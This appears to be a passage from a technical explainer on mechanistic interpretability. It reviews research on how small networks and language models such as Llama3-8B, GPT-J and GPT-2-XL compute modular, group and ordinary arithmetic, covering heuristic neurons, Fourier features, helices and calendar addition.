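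The abstract account convincingly describes what the networks have in common, but it does so by leaving out the step where the Clock and the Pizza differ. That step can matter in practice, because predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires knowing that the Pizza fails on nearly opposite numbers.

### Matrices or cosets?

A similar dispute arose over a harder task, combining rearrangements of five objects. The numbers in modular addition form a group, which is a set of elements with a suitable rule for combining any two into a third. The 120 rearrangements of five objects also form a group, called S5. Its rule is to do one rearrangement and then another, and the order matters.

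Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve such tasks with matrices. A representation of a group assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. In their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and gives each candidate c the score

tr(ρ(ab)·ρ(c⁻¹))

where c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c, and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the Clock is a special case.

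Chughtai and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on S5. Scores from two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits, and using only those scores reduced the test loss by 70%. Networks from different training runs used different representations. The researchers therefore distinguish weak universality, where networks share a general method, from strong universality, where they use the same circuits. Their evidence supported only the weak form.

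Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same architecture and task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* but came to a different conclusion. They found that nearly every neuron responded to cosets, which here are sets such as "all rearrangements that move the object in place 1 to place 5". Apart from one trivial case, they found no sign that the network stored or multiplied matrices.

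Suppose the first rearrangement moves the object from place 1 to some intermediate place. Such a neuron then receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on the place. The second rearrangement fills place 5 from some intermediate place, and the neuron also receives that place's number with the opposite sign. The two numbers cancel only if the intermediate places are the same, in which case the object ends up in place 5. If the sum is positive, the neuron fires and raises the scores of rearrangements that don't move the object to place 5. ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so the network also needs neurons with the signs reversed.

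The answers to all 25 questions of this form together identify any rearrangement of five objects. A single neuron rules out just 24 of the 120 candidates, and only on some inputs. It would look much like a heuristic if examined alone, although the whole set of neurons computes the exact answer.

Stander and colleagues tested their coset account on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one input to the neurons reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss from about 2×10⁻⁶ to 4×10⁻¹³, which they say the matrix account doesn't predict. These results don't single out the coset account. The modular addition network of He and colleagues also still works when the absolute value replaces ReLU. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated the interventions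 on a network in which the coset account couldn't be right, and the results went in the same direction.

Wu and colleagues found that both earlier accounts correctly described individual neurons but not how the neurons work together. Every matrix in the main representation of S5 rearranges the same five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, much as the symmetries of a tetrahedron rearrange its corners. Each neuron is built from a pair of these vectors, and a complete circuit covers all 25 pairs. A neuron's input weights have both the matrix property and the coset property exactly when they come from a set of vectors that the matrices rearrange in this way.

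This also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of S5 much more often than another, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. The common one needs 25 neurons for a complete circuit, while the other needs 100 because its smallest set has ten vectors.

To compare the explanations, Wu and colleagues turned each into a program that reads a network's weights and proves a minimum accuracy without running every input. The coset program proved nothing above 0% for any of 100 networks. The program based on sets of vectors proved at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to check every input, but proved nothing above 0% for roughly half. Many of those networks were built differently, for instance with some of the 25 pairs missing. A failed proof doesn't refute an explanation, since the program may underestimate the accuracy, but the unified account is well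 established for only about half of the networks.

### Multiplication and the wrong basis

In June 2026, *The Discrete-Log Clock* showed that modular multiplication had seemed to need a messier mechanism than addition because of the basis in which researchers described the embedding. In that basis, earlier studies had found that networks trained on multiplication used all frequencies instead of a few.

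The explanation uses discrete logarithms. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 run through every number from 1 to 6, so each number has a logarithm, the power of 3 that produces it:

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Multiplying 4 by 5 modulo 7 amounts to adding their logarithms modulo 6. Those logarithms also happen to be 4 and 5, and their sum modulo 6 is 3, which is the logarithm of 6. This matches direct multiplication, since 4 × 5 = 20 leaves 6 after division by 7. A network can therefore multiply by adding angles if it arranges the numbers around the circle by logarithm. This arrangement looks irregular in numerical order. For example, a wave that alternates between +1 and −1 along the logarithms has the values +1, +1, −1, +1, −1, −1 along the numbers 1 to 6.

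The network in the study had the same architecture and training settings as the one that adds modulo 113, but it learned to multiply the numbers from 1 to 112. The study used the Gini coefficient to measure how evenly the embedding spreads over frequencies. The coefficient is 0 when the spread is perfectly even and close to 1 when a few frequencies dominate.

| | Numerical order | Order by logarithm |
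|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| Key frequencies | 0 | 4 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their energy at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 (96.9%) |

Both columns show the same weights, with only the numbers in a different order. Networks for ten primes between 59 and 113 gave similar results, with four to seven key frequencies each. At modulus 113, about 80% of random starts produced the pattern.

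As with addition, periodic features alone are only suggestive, and the study reports no ablations. An easy one would be to remove frequency 47, the only odd one of the key frequencies (2, 8, 47 and 56). The logarithms of c and 113−c always differ by 56, half of 112, so every even frequency gives these two candidates the same score. If the account is right, the network should be unable to choose between them without frequency 47.

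The logarithmic order comes from the task, and nobody fitted it to the network. This matters because someone free to choose any order for 112 numbers could turn almost any list of values into a smooth curve. Using powers of a different suitable number instead of 3 would only rename the frequencies.

A mechanism that looks disordered may therefore be simple in a basis that nobody has tried. Researchers could guess the right basis here because logarithms have long been known to turn this kind of multiplication into addition. Stander and colleagues had a similar advantage, since S5 has only 156 subgroups and they could check every one for cosets. Recalling a country's capital has no known algebra that would supply such a list of candidates. Whether a change of basis can simplify the mechanisms in language models at all is a separate question.

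## What do individual neurons do when a language model does arithmetic?

The most detailed account of arithmetic in language models, by Nikankin and colleagues, uses individual neurons as its basis, which is the simplest choice. They studied four models: GPT-J (2021), Pythia-6.9B (2023), and Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B (both 2024). None had extra training on arithmetic, and the two older models are bad at it. With operands from 0 to 300, Llama3-8B gets 97% of additions and 96% of subtractions right, while Pythia-6.9B gets 30% and 4%. Most of the detailed results are for Llama3-8B, and the researchers report similar ones for the other three.

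Every prompt has the form "226 - 68 =", and each operand and the answer must be a single token, so the model must produce the whole answer at once, without writing down intermediate steps. To find the components behind correct answers, the researchers used only prompts that the model got right.

### From the whole model to 200 neurons per layer

They began with activation patching. For "226 - 68 =", where the right answer r is 158, the replacement activations came from an unrelated prompt such as "21 + 17 =", where the answer r′ is 38. The researchers scored each component by

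E = ½ · [ (P\*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P\*(r)) / P\*(r) ]

where P and P\* are the probabilities before and after patching. If the patch raises the probability of 38 from 1% to 3% and lowers that of 158 from 90% to 30%, both terms equal 2 and so does E. The measure comes from Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*.

In the resulting circuit, the first MLP layer adds features to each number at its own position. Some of its neurons respond to numbers above 100, for example, and others to numbers ending in 8. A few attention heads then copy the operands and the operator to the final position, the "=" sign. The circuit worked just as well when the researchers blocked any earlier exchange of information between those positions. The model must therefore combine the numbers at the "=" sign, and it does so mostly in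 the MLPs in the upper half of the network. Six attention heads are enough for addition, subtraction and division, but multiplication needs 20.

With mean ablation, the circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96, ranging from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction. Faithfulness here compares the correct answer's logit with the highest logit of any token, so a circuit can score 0.96 on a prompt and still rank a wrong answer first.

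The researchers then patched MLP neurons one at a time at the final position and found that few had a large effect. Keeping the top 200 in each of 16 layers, roughly 1.5% of each layer, was enough for high faithfulness. The important neurons differ between operations. On average, two operations share 54% of the neurons on their combined lists, so the researchers analysed each operation as a separate circuit.

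### How 226 − 68 becomes 158

To see what activates a neuron, Nikankin and colleagues ran the model on every pair of operands and plotted the neuron's activations on a grid with one operand on each axis. To see which numbers it promotes, they applied the unembedding matrix to its output vector, a technique called the "logit lens", and listed the numbers with the highest logits.

The neuron that is active for results between 150 and 180 is in layer 24, and it promotes 157 and 171 as well as 158. The researchers call this a direct heuristic because the neuron's activation depends on both operands and it promotes answers in that range. Another neuron, in layer 29, is active when the result is a multiple of 8, and the tokens it promotes most strongly include 192, 384 and 288. Its rule doesn't apply here, since 158 isn't a multiple of 8.

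An indirect heuristic depends on only one operand. One neuron in layer 16 is active when the second number ends in 8, such as 68. Its strongest tokens are 369, 271 and 761, which have no obvious connection to the answer. Nikankin and colleagues interpret such neurons as writing features for later layers to use. For instance, an even first operand alone doesn't determine whether the answer is even, but two even operands make it even. The paper doesn't trace which later neurons use these features, so the connections between heuristics are the least documented part of its account.

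A simplified calculation shows how weak pushes can settle on one number. Take four rules that 158 satisfies:

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Even | Leaves 3 after division by 5 | Tens digit is 5 | Rules met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **158** | yes | yes | yes | yes | **4** |
| 156 | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 |
| 153 | yes | no | yes | yes | 3 |
| 168 | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| 258 | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |

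Suppose that one neuron implements each of the four rules and adds 1 to the logit of every number that meets it. The logit of 158 rises by 4, more than any other, but 16 numbers gain 3 and hundreds gain 1 or 2, so after the softmax 158 has a probability below 2%. With six neurons for each rule, its probability rises to about 96%. Real neurons' activations vary from prompt to prompt, and they don't raise the logit of every matching number equally. Still, the calculation shows why a model might need many neurons with overlapping rules, even though four rules are enough to identify the answer.

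### Five families of rules

After looking through many activation grids, Nikankin and colleagues defined five families of heuristics:

| Family | Condition | Example | Some of its strongest tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | A number lies in a given interval | Addition, result between 240 and 270 | 254, 255, 253, 256 |
| Modulo | A number leaves a given remainder | Multiplication, result is a multiple of 13 | 585, 936, 546, 637 |
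| Digit pattern | Certain places hold certain digits | Addition, tens digit of the result is 6 | 164, 163, 464, 363 |
| Identical operands | Both operands are equal | Subtraction | 0, 000, 006, 002 |
| Multi-result | The result is one of two to four unrelated numbers | Division, result is 1, 2, 7 or 8 | 8, 446, 770, 7 |

Range, modulo and pattern rules can concern either an operand or the result. Only division has multi-result rules.

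An automatic procedure then tests every important neuron against every rule:

1. It records the neuron's activation for all operand pairs. For a direct heuristic, it multiplies each activation by the logit that the neuron's output vector gives to the right answer, so that the score measures the push towards that answer.
2. It counts the prompts that satisfy the rule. Call this number k.
3. It takes the k prompts on which the neuron scores highest and calculates what fraction of them satisfy the rule.
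4. If the fraction is at least 0.6, the neuron gets that label.

A neuron can have several labels. The addition neuron in the first row of the table is also a digit-pattern neuron, because its ten strongest tokens are the numbers from 250 to 259.

The procedure labelled 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation. The threshold for a label was an overlap of 0.6, which is stronger evidence for some rules than for others. Of the 45,451 subtraction prompts with operands up to 300 and no negative answer, about 9% have a result between 150 and 180. A neuron unrelated to this rule would reach an overlap of about 0.09 by chance, so 0.6 is strong evidence. But half of the prompts have an even first operand, so chance alone gives 0.5 for that rule, and a slight bias toward even numbers is enough for the label. The researchers had no correct labels to compare with, and they chose 0.6 by estimating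 by hand how many false matches and missed matches each threshold produced.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) later partly checked the modulo family, using additions of numbers below 100 in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the output and measured how well that effect distinguished sums that fit a rule from sums that don't. They found clear neurons for every possible last digit, and noisier ones for the tens digit. For divisors from 2 to 9, they found only one neuron that separates odd from even sums and one that tracks divisibility by 5. Rules based on 3 or 7 therefore look doubtful for addition, at least with small numbers. Multiplication may be different, because the ten strongest tokens of the neuron for multiples of 13 are all multiples of 13, which a lenient threshold would not easily explain.

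Arora and colleagues' results also suggest that these neurons aren't reserved for arithmetic. One neuron promotes sums ending in 7, but its automatically generated description is about years such as 2017 and 1797 in text on US presidents.

### What happens when the heuristics are gone

If the labels are right, ablating the neurons for one heuristic should mostly reduce accuracy on prompts to which it applies. Nikankin and colleagues tested this by setting each heuristic's neurons to zero and running 100 prompts to which the heuristic applied and 100 to which it didn't. Accuracy on the first group fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. For most heuristics, accuracy on the second group fell less.

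The paper gives two reasons why accuracy didn't fall further. First, some neurons stay inactive on prompts that satisfy their rule, so ablating them has no effect on those prompts. Second, each prompt satisfies several unrelated rules, so the remaining neurons still make the right answer more likely.

In a second experiment, they started from the prompt and listed the rules that its operands and correct answer satisfied. They then ablated the neurons that best matched those rules. In all four models, accuracy fell much further than when they ablated the same number of random neurons whose rules the prompt didn't satisfy.

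Together these experiments are good evidence that the labels reflect real differences among the neurons, because someone who knew only the labels could choose which neurons to remove for a given problem. They are weaker evidence that the heuristics are independent, because zeroing the neurons that promote 158 would damage the answer even if those neurons all relied on one shared estimate of the difference.

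### Wrong answers and the history of training

Llama3-8B gets some arithmetic prompts wrong. Nikankin and colleagues tested two explanations on 50 prompts it answered correctly and 50 it answered incorrectly. The first was that too few heuristics apply to the prompts it gets wrong. This was false, since those prompts had more associated neurons on average. The second was that the heuristic neurons contribute too little to the correct answer's logit. Their total contribution was slightly higher for the prompts the model got right.

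That supports the second explanation only weakly, because the difference is small and the measure leaves out what the same neurons contribute to the logits of wrong answers. A model makes a mistake when a wrong number gets a higher logit than the right one, so both contributions matter.

The researchers also tested whether the heuristics had replaced an older mechanism during training. They examined published copies of Pythia-6.9B, called checkpoints, from every 10,000 steps of training between step 23,000 and the end at step 143,000. The final heuristic neurons appeared gradually. At the earlier checkpoints, neurons that already had their final role accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution. Ablating 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, which suggests that no other mechanism contributed much.

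This looks very different from grokking, where a general algorithm displaces memorised answers. Nikankin and colleagues place the bag of heuristics between a general algorithm and memorisation, as a combination of many memorised rules. But Pythia-6.9B is a poor model for studying how arithmetic develops. It never learned to subtract, and its best result, 75% on division, is largely due to half of the division prompts having the answer 0. Arithmetic might develop differently in a model that adds reliably. The researchers also started at step 23,000 because it was the first checkpoint with reasonable arithmetic, so they could have missed an earlier mechanism that had disappeared by then.

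### The same sum in symbols, words and code

People rarely give a language model a bare "226 - 68 =", so it matters whether the model uses the same neurons when a problem is written differently. In an early study, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan ranked the units in an MLP layer's output in GPT-J. The top 400 units for sums in digits and the top 400 for sums in number words overlapped by 50%. The overlap between arithmetic and factual questions was 9% to 10%, which is what two random rankings would give.

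In July 2026, Naganna and colleagues tested this more thoroughly in Llama-3-8B and the smaller Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, using arithmetic written as symbols, word problems and Python code. Performance depends heavily on the format. Llama-3-8B gets 97% of multiplications right in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in word problems.

The researchers ranked the neurons separately for each format and kept those near the top of all three lists. The lists agreed best when they contained the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, and longer lists added neurons specific to one format. In Llama-3-8B, the shared set for addition has 784 neurons, about 49 per layer.

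To test whether the shared neurons were sufficient, Naganna and colleagues then mean-ablated every other MLP neuron from layer 16 upwards. For addition and subtraction, faithfulness nearly matched the full model's when they took the shared neurons from the top 100 to 500 per layer. It rose more slowly for multiplication and division. To test whether the shared neurons were necessary, they ablated only those neurons. Faithfulness fell quickly, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

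These tests left all the attention heads and all the MLP layers below layer 16 intact. The shared neurons are therefore enough only to finish a calculation after the rest of the model has read the problem and brought the operands to the final position. Those earlier steps are arguably the harder part of a word problem, and they may well differ between formats. Naganna and colleagues cite earlier research in which the attention connections that were enough for plain arithmetic failed on word problems and code.

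In one experiment, the researchers collected problems that the model solved in code or words but got wrong in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activations at the final position from the successful run into the failed one and changed nothing else. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. For division, it corrected about 90% when the activations came from word problems, but the results were less consistent when they came from code. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost nothing.

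Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures come from wrong activations in a shared circuit rather than from the use of a different circuit. The evidence for shared neurons is strong, since copying activations from a word problem into a symbolic prompt could hardly produce the right answer if the neurons had a different role there. But this repair doesn't show where the failure began. These neurons write the answer, so copying their activations supplies an answer that the model has already worked out elsewhere. That would work even if the original fault lay in an attention head that copied an operand incorrectly.

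The neurons' labels vary more across formats than the set of neurons does. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B belonged to exactly the same families in all three formats. This is far above the 1% to 5% expected by chance, and many of the others kept some of their labels. But the procedure found no label for 24% of the shared neurons in addition and 45% of those in division.

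### Human labels and whole-number tokens

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their families of heuristics depend on what people can recognise in a grid of activations. A neuron with an unfamiliar but regular pattern would remain unlabelled or get a label that only partly fits. Sasaki and colleagues avoid this problem by defining heuristics from the structure of the task, but their definitions don't explain what any particular neuron does.

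In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly matter on the same prompts, without specifying in advance what the groups should do. They used ten million prompts, mostly from web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. They found thousands of groups, including one of 8 neurons for addition and one of 42 for multiplication. Ablating the multiplication group changes the model's completion of "799 = 17 x" from the correct 47 to 43. The same group also helps convert kilometres to miles.

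The group of eight, which lies in layers 18 and 19, is consistent with the figure of 200 neurons per layer. The researchers tested whether it could replace the other MLP neurons in those two layers while the rest of the model worked normally. The method also involves some human choices. Shilov and colleagues added 500,000 prompts for behaviours already known to involve few neurons, and people still had to work out what each group does. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) sorts arithmetic neurons differently, grouping 28 addition neurons in layer 18 of the same model by the period of their responses. This grouping is closer to the Fourier features of the small networks.

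Nikankin and colleagues state another limit: all four models can store a number such as 226 in one token. Column addition requires separate digits, so a model that reads and writes one digit at a time might work differently. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, examined such a model, Gemma 2 9B from 2024. For 347 + 231, its first step only has to produce the 5 of 578. At that step, they found many neurons sensitive to the hundreds digits, a group for the tens digits that was large in only four layers, and none for the units. The tens group may check whether there is a carry into the hundreds. The hundreds group contained 70% to 90% of the MLP neurons in an average layer, which is far too many to show whether individual neurons follow simple rules like those in Llama3-8B.

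## Do language models add by rotating numbers on circles?

Many of the heuristic neurons in Llama3-8B respond to remainders, for instance to numbers that are even or end in 8. Such rules are periodic, and the small networks also add with periodic functions, so several groups have looked for an algorithm like the Clock algorithm in language models. It isn't obvious that they should find one, because a circle suits addition modulo 113, where 112 is next to 0, but ordinary addition never wraps around.

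### Periodic answers in GPT-2

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model from 2019. They first fine-tuned it, or continued its training on a narrower task, to add numbers up to 260 in questions such as "Put together 15 and 93". The model then got 99.7% of unseen problems right.

The researchers used the logit lens to see what the model would answer after each layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the answer was rarely exact but often within 10 of the right one. They then looked at what each layer contributed for 15 + 93. Some layers raised the logits of all numbers near 108, while others raised the logits of numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a particular number. For example, the MLP in layer 33 raised the logits of even numbers, and the attention in layer 40 raised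 those of numbers with the right remainder after division by 5 and by 10.

A Fourier transform of these logits showed strong waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and the MLP layers also produced much longer waves. Neither the short waves nor the long ones can identify the exact answer alone. The numbers 98, 108 and 118 leave the same remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, so the short waves can't separate them. When the researchers kept only the wave with a period of 520, the model's answers clustered around the right one but were wrong about 97% of the time. Adding the five strongest waves in the final logits gives a peak at exactly 108.

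To test whether the model needs these waves, Zhou and colleagues removed either the long ones, with periods above about 10, or the short ones from the layers' outputs. Accuracy on unseen problems changed as follows:

| Layers filtered | Without long waves | Without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

They conclude that the MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer, while the attention layers mainly work out its remainders. The errors fit this account. Without long waves in the MLP layers, the model's answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, but the last digit was still right. Without short waves in the attention layers, the answers were off by less than 6. But the last column shows that the MLP layers help with remainders too. Removing their short waves lowers accuracy very little if the attention layers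 still have theirs, but by about 50 percentage points if they don't.

When the researchers instead trained GPT-2-XL on addition from random weights, it reached 94.4% accuracy and showed no sign of periodic features. Its wrong answers were off by one or two. The much smaller GPT-2-small reached only 54% from scratch. When the researchers started it with number embeddings from a model already trained on text and kept those embeddings fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs.

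Later work by several of the same researchers qualifies this contrast. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also trained transformers from scratch on addition. With numbers short enough to fit in one token, the features the networks learned depended on the training method and the random seed. With numbers of up to nine digits, which take several tokens, the networks reliably learned features with periods of 2, 5 and 10.

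Fu and colleagues also show that periodic features prove little by themselves. Counting how often each number appears in ordinary text gives peaks at the same three periods. An LSTM, an older kind of network, had a stronger period-10 wave in its number embeddings than a transformer trained on the same text. But a linear probe did no better than chance at reading a number's last digit from the LSTM's embeddings, because other variation between numbers swamped the wave. On the transformer's embeddings, the probe got 85% of the way from chance to perfect. Zhou and colleagues' filters avoid this problem because they test what the model uses.

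### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add two numbers from 0 to 99 without fine-tuning. They mostly analyzed GPT-J because its neurons have a simpler formula than Llama's. GPT-J gets 80.5% of these sums right.

They propose that the residual stream at the position of a number a is approximately

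h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The nine quantities in B(a) are the number itself and a Fourier feature (a cosine and a sine) for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a matrix that places each quantity in the residual stream, and the researchers fitted it to the model's activations. A line combined with one circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, so they call the version with four circles a generalised helix. The number 17, for example, is 17 units along the line and at positions 1, 2, 7 and 17 on the circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100 respectively.

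Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the formula by activation patching. They gave GPT-J a problem with a different first number, a′ + b, and replaced the activation at that number with the one the formula predicts for a. If the formula captures what the model uses, the logit of a + b should rise about as much as it does with the real activation. The table gives the average rise at the best layer for each kind of replacement:

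| Replacement | Rise in the logit of a + b |
|---|---|
| Real activation for a | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial of degree nine | 3.09 |

The principal components are the most demanding comparison, because no other nine directions preserve more of the variation in the activations. The helix still did better, which suggests that it preserves the variation that matters for addition. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no effect, and one fitted to 80% of the numbers worked on the remaining 20%.

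This is good evidence that GPT-J takes its inputs for addition from a helix. The model must store numbers in other ways too, because the principal components did better than the helix at multiplying by 1.5, dividing by 5 and solving x − a = 0.

In principle, GPT-J could add using only the line, without the circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to its number representations with an R² of 0.997, but adding positions on that line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums up to 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% right. For numbers from 0 to 99, an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of about 1.6, which is enough to make most sums wrong. The short-period circles are less sensitive to such errors because neighbouring numbers are far apart on them.

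### From two helices to one

GPT-J has 28 layers. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the final position, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and the MLPs in layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. So attention mostly moves numbers in GPT-J, whereas in the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL it supplied most of the information about remainders.

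The researchers identified the two groups of MLPs by replacing each MLP's output with the best-fitting helix for a + b. From layer 14 to 18, the replacement preserved a growing share of the MLP's effect on the answer, and most of that effect passed through later layers. From layer 19 onward, the helix fitted less well and more of the effect went directly to the logits.

They also looked at individual neurons. About 1% of GPT-J's neurons, 4,587 in all, were enough for 80% of the prompts when the researchers mean-ablated the rest. They modelled the input to each of these neurons, before its activation function, as

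N(a, b) = Σₜ [ cₜ·t + Σ_T c_{T,t}·cos(2π(t − d_{T,t})/T) ]

where t is a, b or a + b in turn, T runs over the four periods, and the c's and d's are constants fitted for that neuron. Replacing the neurons' real inputs with these formulas kept about 75% of the performance. In layers 14 to 18 the terms in a and b were the most important, and in later layers the terms in a + b took over. This matches the proposed division of labour.

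But the formula includes a + b from the start, so it can describe a neuron that receives the sum without explaining how the model computed it. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they "do not know the exact mechanism" that combines the two helices. They suspect the model uses the trigonometric identities from the Clock algorithm but couldn't isolate them.

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a layer-by-layer study of LLaMA-3-8B, cites their result as evidence that language models add with an algorithm rather than a bag of heuristics. But the experiments only establish that the model represents the inputs and the answer as helices, not that it uses the Clock to compute the answer. A model that represents all numbers as helices will represent the answer that way too, however it found it. Even a lookup table would pass the test if its answers were stored as helices.

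The evidence is also weaker for Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. Its input numbers fit the helix just as GPT-J's do, but its activations at the final position fit the helix for a + b less well. Kantamneni and Tegmark think that Llama's more complicated neurons may allow it to use additional or modified methods. They note that the neurons Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B look different from those in GPT-J.

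When GPT-J gives a wrong number, it is exactly 10 too low 46% of the time and exactly 10 too high 28% of the time. Circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 would explain this, since two numbers that differ by 10 have the same position on all three. The answers that are 10 too low don't seem to come from failing to carry, because they would then be more common when the last digits add up to 10 or more, and the researchers found no significant difference. Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old, were wrong only by multiples of 10. Nobody outside OpenAI could examine those models' activations, so it is a guess that the same explanation applies to them.

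### Fourteen, then February

Calendar questions are cyclic, so they allow a more direct comparison with the small networks. Finding the month six months after August means adding modulo 12. If language models work as the small networks do, they should add with Fourier features, and the main period for months should be 12.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around one circle and the months around another. They then gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and moved the day's representation to another position on its circle, replacing everything else in the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation, so the circle carries the information about which day it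 is. This made it plausible that the models add by rotating around the circle.

In May 2026, however, Feucht and colleagues reported that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, just as it would for "6+8=". Later layers then turn 14 into February.

The researchers first looked for where the model combines the two inputs. They searched the residual stream for small sets of directions that each carry one quantity. If a set carries the starting month, copying only the values along those directions from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December. At the final position, just before the MLP in layer 18, such swaps worked at least 93% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. Just after that MLP, swapping the starting month worked far less often, but swapping the answer now worked, so the MLP must do much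 of the combining.

They then copied sums between tasks. Copying the sum from "6+8=" into any question about months made the model answer February, and across different sums this worked about as often as the model normally answers such questions correctly. Copying from "six months after August" into an addition problem made it answer 14. The model gave different numbers for sums of 9 and 21, though both correspond to September, so it hadn't yet reduced the sum modulo 12. Copying from months into addition produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and never produced a month. The extra 100 may appear because calendar sums never need a hundreds digit.

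The calendar circle is missing where the addition happens. Probes detect it at the position of the starting month or day throughout the network. At the final position, they can't reliably detect a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the model has combined the inputs.

The model's mistakes are also evidence against rotation. If the model rotated numbers on a circle, finding the month four months after November would be no harder than finding the month four months after January. But Llama-3.1-8B answers every month question correctly when the sum is at most 12, and only 55% of those with larger sums. The corresponding figures are 95% and 65% for weekdays, and 100% and 61% for hours.

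Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, studied the weekday circle in the same model and found that it behaves like seven separate points. As they moved the activation steadily around the circle in layer 2, the model's predictions hardly changed near each day and then changed quickly between days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, as if the circle also measured time within the day. Gupta and colleagues confirmed such shifts but found that they were at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were at least 44° apart. Adding "very rainy" had a similarly small effect. Moving an activation halfway to the next day hardly changed the hour that the model predicted for an event. These results make it less likely that the model uses the circle as a continuous scale, but they don't exclude rotation by whole days, which needs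 only seven points.

Llama therefore adds with Fourier features and uses several periods in parallel, as predicted from the small networks. But the prediction that the periods would come from the task failed. For months, the periods are 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, which suit decimal numbers, and the circle of twelve plays no visible part in the addition. An interpreter who found that circle and assumed the model used the Clock algorithm would have been wrong.

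### The addition neurons in layer 18

Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18. They chose the neurons whose output vectors lie mostly in the directions that carry the sum, using a cutoff set by eye. The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron's activation rises and falls with its period as the sum increases, and the neuron writes to the Fourier feature with the same period.

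The researchers tested these neurons by setting them to zero, by setting all the others in the layer to zero and by reversing the sign of the 28 activations. All other layers continued to work normally. For the calendar tasks, the figures cover steps of up to one full cycle:

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 in layer 18 | Without the 28 | Signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers 1 to 100 | 95% | 86% | 24% | 3% |
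| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 15% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 20% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 16% |

So few neurons rarely have such a large effect in a model of this size, and the effect on all four tasks is strong evidence that the tasks share one mechanism. But the 28 neurons don't account for all of the model's ability to add. When they are the only neurons active in layer 18, most of the new errors in addition occur when both numbers are large, so the list probably omits some neurons with long periods. Without the 28, the model still gets 24% of additions right, compared with 0.5% by chance.

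The question "It is currently 18:00. What time will it be in four hours?" shows how the groups work together. Each group solves its own small addition problem:

| Period | 18 | 4 | Sum on the circle | Answers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 2, 4, 6, … |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 7, which is 2 | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22, … |
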